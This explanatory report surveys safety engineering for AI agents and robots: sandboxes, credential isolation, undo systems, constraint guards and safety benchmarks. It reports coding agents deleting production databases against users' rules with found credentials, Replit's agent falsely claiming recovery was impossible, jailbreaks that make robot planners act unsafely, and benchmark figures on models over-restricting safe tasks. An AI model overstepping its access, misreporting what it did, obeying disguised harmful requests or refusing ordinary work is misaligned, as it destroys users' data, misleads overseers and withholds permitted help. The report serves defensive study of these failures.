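OpenAI's Codex starts with its sandbox on and network access off. The sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS and seccomp or bubblewrap on Linux. By default, commands can read files almost anywhere but write only in the working folder. Windows provides no equivalent that suits a coding agent, so until OpenAI built one, Windows users had to either approve nearly every command or let Codex run without restrictions.

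In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen explains why Windows' built-in options did not suit Codex. AppContainer is meant for applications whose needs are known in advance, but a coding agent may run any program on the computer. Microsoft's disposable virtual machine would have separated the agent from the user's real project and tools, and it is also missing from home editions of Windows.

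OpenAI's first version gave sandboxed commands an additional identity. Windows allowed a write only if both the user and this identity had permission, so Codex could limit writes to the working folder. Codex had no similar way to enforce the network limit. It changed settings so that common tools would fail to connect, but a program could ignore those settings. Wiesen calls this protection "advisory" and considered it too weak to keep.

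Windows Firewall could enforce the limit, but it couldn't distinguish the agent's commands from other programs run by the same user. The current version therefore runs commands under separate Windows accounts, and the firewall blocks all outgoing connections from one of them. Setting up the accounts requires an administrator's permission. OpenAI keeps a version without the separate accounts as a fallback.

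The cloud version of Codex protects credentials by removing them before the agent starts, according to *Running Codex Safely* (Vaughan, 2026). Codex first downloads the software the project needs, with network access and any necessary passwords available. The agent then works without those passwords and, by default, offline. This is simpler than masking, but an agent that has to log in to a service during its task needs another method.

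### What isolation costs

A sandbox needs configuration because some ordinary tools don't work inside it. In Claude Code's sandbox, Docker fails, and most database clients can't connect because they don't use the sandbox's proxy. The user can exclude a tool from the sandbox, but the tool then runs with the user's full access. If the tool needs only one more folder or domain, allowing that keeps more of the protection.

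Start-up failures can leave users without protection they believe they have. The Linux sandbox needs two additional packages, recent versions of Ubuntu block bubblewrap by default, and the sandbox does not run directly on Windows. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code normally runs commands without it. Anthropic provides a setting that makes the program exit instead, which is safer where an organisation requires isolation. In local Cowork sessions, by contrast, commands stop working if the virtual machine fails, but the file and web tools continue to work. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* mentions failures on Windows caused by a stopped system service and by storage settings that place new files on a second drive.

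Virtual machines also use more of the computer's resources. In *Inside Claude Cowork*, Pluto Security found that the local virtual machine had four processor cores, 4 GB of memory and a 10 GB disk image. NVIDIA considers this overhead often modest compared with that of running the language model.

Isolation may also conflict with a company's security monitoring. Many companies install software that monitors employees' computers for signs of an intrusion, but it can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can collect event logs afterwards, though Anthropic acknowledges that this does not replace live monitoring. Moving the session to the cloud doesn't solve the problem because the work then happens outside the company's computers. A company that must monitor its systems continuously may have to choose weaker isolation that lets its security software monitor the agent.

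### Failures that changed the designs

Anthropic received three reports of project files causing code to run before the user had agreed to trust the project. Claude Code now waits for the user's consent before reading a project's settings. That consent does not cover changes the agent might make later, so NVIDIA advises that agents never be able to modify their own configuration files, even with the user's approval. Claude Code's sandbox blocks commands from writing to most such files, and the user can remove this protection only by turning off file isolation entirely.

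In another case, data left Cowork through one of Anthropic's own services, which was on the list of allowed destinations. Cowork needs that service to work, so Anthropic could not remove it from the list and instead added a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token. Anthropic now treats permission to reach a domain as permission to use every function available there. A list of domains cannot allow reading from a site while blocking uploads to it, but a narrower tool or a proxy that checks the kind of request can.

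In an internal exercise, Claude Code leaked credentials in 24 of 25 runs after someone deceived the employee who was using it. The request came from a legitimate user, so there was nothing suspicious for the model's safeguards to detect. Anthropic's remedy is to keep credential files where the agent can't access them and to block data from being sent to unapproved destinations. These limits would work even if nobody recognised the deception.

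Anthropic also found that the hardened software it used held up better than the parts it had built itself, such as the proxy that failed in the Cowork case. The hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp proved dependable, and people had tested and attacked them for years before agents existed. Developers can't avoid custom parts completely. The repair for Cowork was another custom proxy, and the Codex team had to build much of its Windows sandbox because no suitable product existed. But developers can keep custom parts small and review them most carefully. Willison adds that outsiders find it hard to know how far to trust a sandbox without detailed documentation, which he praised Anthropic's account for providing.

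### What survives the sandbox

A temporary sandbox disappears at the end of a session, but information the agent has saved may remain in the product's memory of earlier conversations, a project's standing instructions or files in a shared folder. If planted text gets into any of these, it enters every later session that loads it, even in a new sandbox.

Memory can also connect products that otherwise run separately. Cowork tasks in the cloud can use Claude's memories from chats, and information from those tasks carries back to chat. Local Cowork sessions do not use this memory. A user who starts a fresh sandbox to get rid of a suspicious document therefore also needs to check what the agent remembered from it.

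Anthropic expects developers to use classifiers more to inspect saved material when a session starts. NVIDIA recommends preventing the agent from changing files of standing instructions and rebuilding long-lived sandboxes regularly, for example weekly. Rebuilding also removes old passwords and private code, which would otherwise make a later break-in more damaging. Adam and colleagues suggest recording the source of each stored instruction. A note from a stranger's email would then keep that label and could not later pass for a request from the user. CaMeL's labels work similarly within a single task, but labels for memory would have to last across sessions.

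A similar problem arises when a subagent reads untrusted material for an orchestrator. If the subagent reads a web page and returns only a date and a price, this protects the orchestrator from most of the page's text. But if the orchestrator trusts the answer simply because it came from another part of the same system, text planted on the page may influence the orchestrator more than if it had read the page directly.

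In Claude Code, subagents run in the same process as the main session and use the same sandbox configuration, so the command sandbox doesn't separate them from the main agent. The orchestrator should therefore treat a subagent's answer as no more trustworthy than the least trusted material used to produce it. FIDES applies the same rule to combined data.

If several agents act with their user's full permissions, the user also can't withdraw access from one without interrupting the rest. Cowork's session tokens make it possible to withdraw a single agent's access within that product. Anthropic has not settled whether agents that work across products should have their own identities or inherit their user's permissions, and suggests that the answer may combine the two.

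## Coding agents that deleted production databases

In July 2025, during a declared freeze on changes, Replit's agent deleted a company's production database, the one its customers relied on. An agent from Cursor did the same to a small company called PocketOS in April 2026. Both agents used access that they already had or found while working, so neither had to escape from a sandbox. In both cases the user believed that a written rule forbade the deletion.

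Coding agents have caused many less publicised failures. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) cites a count by Al Hasan and Biswas, who confirmed 547 safety failures among 16,586 issues and rated 326 of them high or critical in severity. Over 65% occurred while the agent was fixing a bug or setting something up.

### Replit, July 2025

Replit lets people build and run web applications by describing them to an agent. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, had been building an application this way for nine days. He had declared a "code and action freeze" (Fortune, 2025), meaning the agent should change nothing. SaaStr's own account, *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, counts eleven warnings in capital letters.

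The agent could write to the live data throughout the freeze. SaaStr had not realised that Replit used the same database for development and for customers. After some queries returned nothing, the agent ran a command that erased the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

The agent later wrote that it had "panicked", according to 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer*. A model composes such an explanation after the event, so it is weak evidence of the cause. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, a return to an earlier saved state, was impossible. Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked after all, in a post that LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reprints. The Stack (2025) quotes Replit's description of a rollback that includes database changes, but SaaStr says that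 the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation.

Neon, which supplied the databases for Replit's applications, typically kept up to seven days of changes. Replit could open a database as it was at any moment in that period without first making a full copy. If Lemkin had believed the agent and waited until the period passed, he might have lost the chance to recover his data.

The reported number of warnings and size of the loss come from Lemkin and his company. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on 20 July that an agent working in development had deleted production data, which he called "unacceptable". NDTV (2025) reported that he promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation.

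Replit began giving applications separate development and production databases that weekend. It also improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can discuss plans without changing anything. SaaStr doubted that this mode would enforce a freeze.

According to Replit's *Development and production*, the agent can no longer modify the production database and reads it through a read-only copy. Its work can still affect live data, because when the user publishes a new version, Replit applies changes in the development database's structure, such as a deleted column, to production. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval. The restriction covers only the database that Replit manages, so an agent given the password to an outside database could still delete data there.

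### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car-rental businesses. On 24 April, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working in the company's staging environment, where developers test changes before release. The next day, PocketOS's founder, Crane, published an account titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, the agent ran into mismatched credentials and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at the hosting company Railway. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume with a single request. The volume contained the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

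Crane had not asked for any deletion. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive git commands, which alter a project's code history, unless the user requested them. Crane treated the deletion as a breach of this rule, as did the agent when it later explained its actions, but the rule does not mention storage volumes. Crane was therefore relying partly on an assumption about what the rule covered.

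Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says nothing warned him that it could also delete volumes. Railway confirmed much of this. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the token covered the whole account, the broadest access available, and that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the narrower options obvious.

The two accounts differ on how Railway's tokens could be limited. Crane says they could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, while Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to a workspace, a project or one environment. A token limited to staging should have protected the production volume. But Crane needed to manage domains, and a token for the production environment might still have been able to delete its storage, because these limits restrict where a token works, not what it can do there.

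Crane also lost access to the volume's backups. He cites a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups, whereas Abdelwahab says the deletion made them look unavailable in Railway's interface. The newest copy Crane could use was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS helped the businesses reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. This account of the harm comes only from Crane, who wrote it before Railway had recovered the data.

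On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). The data may have come from the offsite backups that Abdelwahab says Railway keeps for disasters.

Users who deleted a volume on Railway's website already had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, but deletions requested by programs took effect at once. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced the same 48-hour delay for requests from programs. Railway also began delaying the deletion of backups and said it would reconsider how it presents the different tokens.

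### Limiting the damage of a wrong decision

Replit's database accepted the agent's command during the freeze, and Railway's server treated a request from an agent like any other request with a valid token. The written rules could affect only what the models proposed. Crane concludes that enforcement belongs in the token system and in the software that carries out deletions.

Separating development from production would have prevented the Replit accident, since the agent would have erased only test records. PocketOS had a separate staging environment, but this gave no protection because the same token worked in staging and production. Credentials therefore have to be separated too. Under least privilege, Crane's token would have allowed only domain changes.

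Delayed deletion helps when a credential is too broad. The server hides the data and erases it later, so the owner has time to reverse the decision. Railway's 48-hour delay would have been ample for Crane, who noticed the loss quickly. If an agent deletes something rarely used on a Friday evening, the delay may run out before anyone looks. The delay also covers only the deletion of whole volumes, so an agent logged in to the database could still erase every row inside one. Abdelwahab's claim that the problem "can't happen moving forward" is therefore true only of the kind of request that caused it.

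Snapshots, or saved copies of a system's state, can also restore deleted rows. They protect the data only if the agent's credentials don't allow it to delete them, which rules out copies kept in the same volume. They also have to be frequent enough, because a company that takes them nightly can lose up to a day's work, and restoring the whole database discards any legitimate entries made since the last snapshot. SaaStr's experience is a reason to test recovery in advance rather than rely on the agent's account of what can be recovered.

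A dry run reports what a command would do without carrying it out. Replit goes further by letting the user test a new release against a temporary copy of production. This would reveal a missing column before customers noticed it, provided the user tries the part of the application that needs that column.

Crane wants irreversible operations to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete. One of his suggestions, typing the volume's name, would not meet that standard, because an agent can type it as easily as a person can. A message to the owner's phone would meet it, as long as the agent has no access to the phone.

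### Undo in STRATUS

An agent can also make its first mistake worse by trying to repair it. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer at Starkey Hearing, warns of this in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026). One remedy is to return the system to its earlier state before the agent tries anything else.

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built this into a team of agents that repairs failing cloud services without human help. One agent detects failures and another diagnoses them, and a sandbox restricts both to commands that change nothing. A third agent carries out repairs, and a fourth undoes them when necessary. STRATUS measures the severity of the system's state s as

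μ(s) = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L,

where A is the number of alerts, V the number of broken service commitments and L the number of unhealthy machines. The weights are positive, and a complete outage counts as infinitely severe. With invented weights of 1, 2 and 3, a service with five alerts, two broken commitments and two unhealthy machines would score 5 + 4 + 6 = 15.

Chen and colleagues give the example of a repair that installs a faulty image, which is a packaged copy of the software:

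1. The repair agent records the current state, whose severity is 15.
2. It shuts down all running copies of the service, switches the service to the faulty image and starts three new copies. Severity rises to 24 and then 30.
3. The agent compares the two ends of the attempt. Since 30 is greater than 15, it calls the undo agent.
4. The undo agent works backwards through the list of changes and restores the state recorded with each. Severity returns to 15, and the repair agent can try another plan.

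STRATUS compares only the start and the end because a good repair may make things worse for a while.

| Repair | Severity during the attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Move work off a machine | 12 → 18 → 9 | Kept |
| Upgrade the service | 15 → 22 → 11 | Kept |
| Install a faulty image | 15 → 24 → 30 | Undone, back to 15 |

If STRATUS had reversed the upgrade at 22, it would have abandoned a repair that worked. Customers still experience the bad period in between, so STRATUS limits each attempt to 20 commands.

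Chen and colleagues prove that once an attempt has ended, the system is no worse than when the failure began. Each attempt either ends with a severity score no higher than it started with or returns the system to its state before the attempt, so repeated attempts cannot raise the score. The proof assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time and that undo restores the earlier state exactly.

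To satisfy the second assumption, STRATUS refuses any command it cannot undo, or converts it into one it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. This rule would have required STRATUS to refuse the deletion at Railway, because the user had no way to reverse it in April. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it remains difficult to perfectly undo changes to an application's own data and effects on outside systems.

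The guarantee also covers only what the score measures. A database with empty tables can answer every query promptly and may raise no alert. STRATUS would therefore keep a repair that erased customer records but left the score unchanged.

### Test results and newer work

STRATUS repaired at least 1.5 times as many simulated cloud failures as the best earlier agents on two test suites, AIOpsLab and ITBench. Chen and colleagues attribute much of its success on complex repairs to undoing failed attempts and trying again. According to *Incident-Arena* (2026), however, AIOpsLab accepts a repair if every service is running afterwards, a check that would not reveal missing data. *Incident-Arena* gives the agent limited permissions and checks the repair while traffic continues or after the affected service restarts.

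Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), a team that included several of STRATUS's designers, later built *SREGym*, a harder test with 90 problems. It added hardware and operating-system faults, harmless disturbances that could distract the agent, and failures with several causes. STRATUS, Claude Code and Codex, run with newer models, repaired between 40.4% and 78.5% of failures, depending on the agent and model. The agents handled faults in applications well but did much worse on faults elsewhere in the system. These figures measure successful repairs, not how often undo prevented further damage.

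Other researchers want more protection before the agent acts. *POLAR* (2026) objects that people can inspect a STRATUS rollback only after the action has run, and argues for setting out the recovery path in advance. *AOI* (2026) criticises STRATUS for tying reasoning too closely to execution. In AOI's design, one component observes but cannot run commands, a second investigates without changing anything, and a third may run only commands on a fixed list.

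STRATUS reverses changes to particular cloud resources, but a coding agent also installs software, edits files and starts programs. *StateFork* (2026), from Columbia University's DAPLab, introduced two open-source tools that save and restore the whole computing environment and let an agent try several approaches in separate branches. Tools like these cannot reverse what the agent has done to someone else's system.

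### Actions that cannot be undone

*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions by what it takes to reverse them. Some, such as reading a file, change nothing, and some can be undone exactly. Others can only be compensated for, as when a traveller cancels a ticket and pays a fee. The rest are irreversible because no remedy exists or the remedy costs too much.

The paper counts a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. The recipient still has the original, however, and may already have acted on it. Likewise, a company can replace a leaked password, but it cannot take back a customer's leaked medical history. *Task-State Governance* (2026) lists completed financial settlements and deleted account archives as irreversible, and recommends that software mark such steps so that an undo button does not mislead the user. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for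 Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires explicit authorisation for any action that nobody can compensate for.

The owner of a system can sometimes move an action from one group to another. Railway did this by adding the 48-hour delay, and an email service can do it by holding each message for a minute before sending it.

Few researchers have built undo into agents that run for long periods. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works and found a rollback mechanism in only 27. It also warns that restarting an agent can repeat its effects on the outside world. If a harness restores an agent to a point before it paid an invoice, the agent may pay the invoice again, so the record of payments and messages must not be rolled back.

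## A robot whose safety rules depend on its surroundings

A robot can cause injuries, such as a scalded hand, that can't always be undone the way a deleted database can be restored from a backup. People therefore have to stop its dangerous actions beforehand. This is hard because the same action can be safe in one place and dangerous in another. For example, pouring water is safe over a sink but dangerous over a power strip. A rule that always allows pouring would permit the accident, but banning it would make a kitchen robot useless.

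A longer list of forbidden actions doesn't help much when the same action can be safe or dangerous depending on the robot's surroundings. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) defines a household hazard by an action, the kinds of object involved and the state of those objects. Wiping a stove burner is a hazard only while the burner is hot. The paper lists 41 hazards, and applying them to the objects in 181 simulated home scenes produced 732,370 pairs of an action and a scene, some safe and some not. A coded rule can cover many such cases if it can look up the facts, as the refund check did in the company's order records, but nobody keeps a record of what is lying on a kitchen counter.

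### Labelled harms in text games

Before the robot tests, researchers used games to study the conflict between reaching goals and avoiding harm. MACHIAVELLI, which Pan and colleagues released in 2023, consists of 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes. In each scene the agent picks from a list of actions, and labels record whether a choice involves deception, killing, stealing or other harm. The agent earns points for reaching goals, so researchers can compare its score with the harm it does.

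A developer can steer a language model in these games by adding a moral statement to its prompt. For an agent trained by trial and error to earn points, Pan and colleagues used a penalty on harmful choices:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − λ if the harm score of action a exceeds γ, and Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) otherwise.

Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of how valuable action a is in scene s. A separate model supplies the harm score, γ is the threshold for counting an action as harmful, and λ is the size of the penalty. Suppose stealing a key is worth 10 and asking for it is worth 7. A penalty of 5 lowers the value of stealing to 5, so the agent asks. If stealing were worth 13, the same penalty would lower it only to 8 and the agent would still steal, so the penalty discourages harm but doesn't prohibit it.

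In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared these methods on ten of the games. They also tested their own method, which leaves the trained agent unchanged and combines its ratings of possible actions with those of harm classifiers while it plays.

| Agent | Game points | Ethical violations (random play = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 |
| Trained for points alone | 29.7 | 162 |
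| Trained with the harm penalty | 27.7 | 106 |
| Trained for points, classifiers given half the weight | 15.6 | 100 |
| Language model | 12.8 | 104 |
| Language model with a moral statement | 12.4 | 97 |

The penalty removed about a third of the violations and lowered the score by only 7%. Mixing in the classifiers lowered the score by almost half, but it needs no retraining and lets a developer change the balance at any time. When the classifiers had full control, killings fell from 162 to 50 on the same scale, but the agent scored no better than random play.

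The language model was Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023 that barely beat random play even without the moral statement, so its results are weak evidence of how instructions affect a capable agent. *AI Deception* (2023) reports that GPT-4, which Pan and colleagues had used, also showed a sharp trade-off between behaving ethically and reaching its goals. The evidence for current models comes from the physical safety tests covered below, which measure a different kind of harm.

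### How RoboGuard turns rules into constraints

The harms in the games were already labelled, but a robot in an unfamiliar building needs a way to identify them on the spot. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) built RoboGuard, described in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, to do this for robots that plan with a language model. Suppose a user asks a wheeled robot patrolling an office park whether the sidewalks are clear.

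1. Before the robot starts work, its designer writes a few general rules and lists the robot's functions, such as going to a place or inspecting an object. The rules in the main experiment were to respect privacy, to harm nobody and to avoid hazardous areas.
2. As the robot moves, software builds a map from its camera and laser scanner. The map lists places and objects, which places connect, and where each object can be reached from. It might show a person at `sidewalk_2`.
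3. A protected language model receives the rules, the functions and the map. It never receives the user's request, so a malicious user cannot argue with it directly. It works through the rules one at a time and writes specific constraints, with a reason for each.
4. Ordinary software runs the proposed plan against the constraints, action by action, and accepts it only if it satisfies them all.

The constraints are in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. For a person on the sidewalk, the protected model wrote:

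`G(!goto(sidewalk_2))`

`G` means "always", `!` means "not", and `goto(sidewalk_2)` is the action of driving to that place. The robot must therefore never go there. A constraint can also concern what happens afterwards:

`G(goto(doorway_1) -> F(!goto(doorway_1)))`

The arrow means "implies" and `F` means "at some later point", so whenever the robot goes to the doorway, it must eventually leave. This keeps it from blocking an exit permanently, but `F` sets no deadline, so a robot that stood there for an hour before leaving would still comply.

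The customer-service checks also included rules about the order of tool calls, but those were written before the conversation began. Earlier work on robots, such as *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023), also enforced temporal-logic constraints that people had specified in advance. RoboGuard generates new constraints as the map changes. A kitchen robot with a pouring function might receive `G(!pour(desk_1))` while a power strip lies on the desk, but no such constraint for the sink.

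Ravichandran and colleagues want RoboGuard to change an unsafe plan as little as possible, and they base it on an existing method for reconciling conflicting requirements. The simplified algorithm they print, however, discards the whole plan if it violates any constraint and returns only the constraints. The robot then behaves safely but may do none of its task. If the plan satisfies every constraint, the algorithm returns it unchanged.

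They also prove that the final plan always satisfies the constraints, whatever the planning model proposes. Like LeanGuard's proofs for customer service, this proof does not establish whether the constraints are the right ones. In the experiments, RoboGuard failed when the protected model left out a constraint, for example one that depended on recognising that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool.

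### Results with malicious users

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard mainly against users trying to make the robot do harm, which they regard as the worst case. They wrote ten versions of each of seven harmful requests, such as blocking an emergency exit or driving into a person, and ran each version in three kinds of simulated environment, for a total of 210 trials per type of attack. They also used ten safe tasks to check whether RoboGuard interfered with ordinary work. GPT-4o was both the planner and the protected model.

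| Simulated test | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Safe tasks completed | 100% | 100% |
| Unsafe plans executed, plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Unsafe plans executed, strongest attack prepared in advance | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Unsafe plans executed, attacker can inspect RoboGuard and the map | Not measured | 5.2% |

The planner refused nearly every harmful request stated plainly, so RoboGuard mattered mostly when an attacker had disguised the request. In the office-building tests, unsafe plans rose from 4.3% to 12.8% when the protected model did not reason step by step. On a real robot, the attack worked every time without RoboGuard and never with it, but the cases at the real sites were easier for RoboGuard than those in the simulations.

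The perfect score on safe tasks is less impressive than it looks, because none of the tasks, such as "find me a place to sit" or "is the door closed?", required the robot to approach anyone. A ban on going to `sidewalk_2` would also stop a robot from bringing a tool to the person there. The designer can avoid this problem by choosing rules that suit the setting. In a disaster-response test, Ravichandran and colleagues left out the privacy rule and told the robot to keep out of first responders' way, so it could go to people and check whether they were hurt.

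### When the map is wrong

RoboGuard can only protect people who are on the map. In one real-world trial, the robot was asked to find and hit a person, and the map showed nobody at first. RoboGuard allowed the robot to explore and wrote a constraint only once the person had appeared on the map. If the camera had missed the person, there would have been no constraint to enforce. The reverse error is safer, but if a person leaves and the map still shows them, a route stays closed for no reason.

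Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a badly corrupted map would cause safety failures and that preventing this requires safeguards on perception. In tests by Robocurve, robots exceeded the accepted level of risk in 27% of tests, and in 88% when the researchers deliberately blurred the camera images, according to Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii*. Those robots did not run RoboGuard, but a guard that relies on the same blurred images would have a poor map.

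Temporal logic also doesn't represent speed or momentum, so it is better suited to choosing a route than to controlling the force of a grip. Google DeepMind puts several layers of protection in its robots for this reason. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a model reasons about what would be dangerous in a given scene, and separate low-level systems handle physical safety, such as avoiding collisions. A collision system can stop the arm before it hits someone without identifying the person, but it cannot distinguish a power strip from a chopping board.

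### Recognising danger in a scene

DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test that kind of common-sense judgement. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents the second version, which draws on injury reports from about 100 American hospitals. It has 319 written scenarios, 287 generated videos and 164 images, each paired with a limit on the robot, such as the most it can lift with one arm.

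GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury in written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average. They were less accurate at judging how an action would change the risk, with a best score of 74%. When the scenarios moved from text to video, accuracy fell by 27 points for Opus 4.1 and 40 points for GPT-5. The tested models did worst on the image test, which asked them to point to objects that the robot could handle within its limits. Their choices broke those limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. All of these models have since been replaced, but the pattern matters for a guard like RoboGuard because it suggests that a model may recognise a danger described in text but miss it in an image.

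Farag and colleagues gave each model a complete written description of the scene, so the tests did not depend on perception. Qwen3-32B, a downloadable model, judged single actions correctly 92.6% of the time. But the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, completed only 78.2% of 243 household tasks without creating a hazard, and no other model reached 65%. These tasks took about 21 steps on average, in scenes with 12 potential hazards. An agent that avoided each of 12 independent hazards 95% of the time would avoid all of them in only 54% of tasks, so an agent that usually judges single actions correctly can still produce unsafe plans.

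Written safety guidelines helped strong models much more than weak ones. They raised Gemini 3 Pro's share of safe, completed tasks from 35.8% to 67.5%, but Qwen2.5-72B's only from 16.1% to 18.5%. Worked examples of safe plans helped every model. When asked to review their plans for hazards, most models became safer still, though some completed fewer tasks. GPT-5-mini's share of hazard-free plans rose from 60.9% to 70.0%, but it finished so many fewer tasks that its share of safe, completed tasks fell from 53.1% to 48.1%.

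### Current models and excessive caution

Early agents rarely refused dangerous orders. In SafeAgentBench, a 2024 set of 750 household tasks, the most cautious of eight agents refused only 10% of the explicitly hazardous ones, according to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026). Current models rarely obey such orders, but they often restrict safe tasks.

*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen models on single images and short image sequences from homes, workplaces and public places. Each model chose whether the robot should proceed, proceed with precautions, ask a question or refuse. For sequences, it could also choose to have the robot recover from a failure or call a human. An answer counted as fully correct only if the model also identified the danger and proposed a workable next step.

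| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct, single images | 56.1% | 55.8% |
| Fully correct, image sequences | 61.5% | 57.2% |
| Risky single-image tasks allowed to proceed as they were | 4.6% | 6.5% |
| Safe single-image tasks not simply allowed to proceed | 49.2% | 41.7% |

Opus 5.5 had the best overall score, but it held back on or added conditions to almost half of the safe tasks in single images. A household robot that did this would question or refuse so much routine work that its owner might switch the checks off, as many Claude Code users did. Even when Astra chose the right response and named the right risk in sequences that called for precautions, its handling still failed 27.1% of the time.

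Training can make the imbalance worse. Qwen3.5-2B, a very small model, initially let the robot proceed in 75% of risky sequences. After Cui and colleagues trained it on 40,000 safety examples, it stopped doing so, but the share of safe sequences it restricted rose from 10.5% to 71.9%. The scenes were generated videos and no robot carried out the answers, so these figures measure the model's decisions rather than actual accidents.

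### Robots in factories and homes

DeepMind's newer ASIMOV-Agentic tests, released in July 2026, cover the model that supervises a working robot. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, they check whether the model refuses tasks outside the robot's limits, stops the robot when hardware fails or a person comes too close, and asks for help when an instruction is ambiguous. Gemini Robotics ER 2, the model launched with the tests, is meant to halt the robot when someone is near and resume once the area is clear, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*.

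In November, DeepMind followed with ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a collection of disguised requests for unsafe actions. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026) says Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them and ER 2 resisted 82%, while UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* gives 98.8% and 73.5%. Both sets of figures come from the company, and no outside group has verified them. They measure resistance to people with bad intentions, and a model could score well by refusing too many requests.

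DeepMind's figures for Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Argon supervises, are more relevant to work in a shared space. The new model checks the robot's reasoning as it moves, so that it can change course around a hazard. DeepMind says this raised the rate of safely completed tasks by 33% with obstacles nearby and by 43% with people nearby. Humanoid robots running the model also sorted metal brackets on active Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, and sorted 96% of the parts correctly. That figure doesn't measure how often a robot endangered the people working beside it.

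## Teams of agents that research and write software

Most of the agents in the earlier cases worked alone or, like those in STRATUS, in a small team with fixed roles. Developers now also put dozens or hundreds of agents on one job. Agents working at the same time can finish sooner, and together they can read more than one agent alone, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text. But if the orchestrator divides the work badly, many agents waste their effort at once, and agents that share files can destroy each other's changes.

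Several builders of such teams have described them in detail. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) covers Research, a feature that answers questions by searching the web and the user's documents. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a February 2026 experiment in building a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports on Cursor's attempt to build a web browser in January 2026. Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) explains how agents translated Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the language Zig into Rust.

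| Project | Agents at once | Who divides the work | Duration | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Usually 3–5 subagents | A lead agent | Minutes | About 15 times the text of a chat |
| C compiler | 16 | Each agent picks its own task | Two weeks | Just under $20,000 |
| Cursor's browser | Hundreds | Planning agents | Almost a week | Not published in dollars |
| Bun | 64 at the peak | Workflows that Sumner supervised | 11 days | About $165,000 |

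The builders reported these figures themselves, and Carlini and Sumner both work for Anthropic, whose models they used. Projects on this scale are unusual. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* cites a study from late 2025 in which 68% of agents in commercial use took at most ten steps before a person intervened.

### Briefs for parallel research

When a user submits a question to Research, the lead agent makes a plan and saves it outside the conversation, in case the conversation grows so long that the plan is cut from it. It then writes a brief for each subagent. The subagents search separately and return their findings, and the lead agent decides whether to start more subagents. Finally, another agent matches the claims in the report to their sources.

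Anthropic learned that a lead agent's brief to a subagent needs an objective, a format for the answer, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits on the task. At first the lead agent could write a brief as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others investigated the same 2025 supply chains. The lead agent might do better to ask one subagent for a dated list of the causes of the 2021 crisis, drawn from company filings, and assign 2025 to another.

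Research, with Claude Opus 4 leading subagents that ran on the cheaper Sonnet 4, scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal test. It did especially well on questions that split into independent parts, such as naming every board member of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500. Anthropic found most programming tasks less suitable because their parts depend on each other.

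The team also used far more tokens, the word fragments that models process and companies charge for. A single agent typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a team used about 15 times as many as a chat, or nearly four times as many as the single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in scores. Much of the 90.2% gain may therefore come from using more tokens, which a single agent could also do up to a point.

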